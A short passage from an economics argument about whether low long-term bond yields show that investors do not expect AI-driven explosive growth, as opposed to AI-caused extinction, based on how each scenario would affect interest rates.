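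The objection is weaker for a boom than for extinction. If AI made the economy grow very fast, companies would compete for funds and push up interest rates even if no household had prepared for it. Investors who foresaw this would want a higher yield on thirty-year bonds today, however much other people were saving. Extinction would bring no such period of high rates, so if people who fear it keep saving, nothing else will push yields up. Low yields are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth than that they do not expect extinction.
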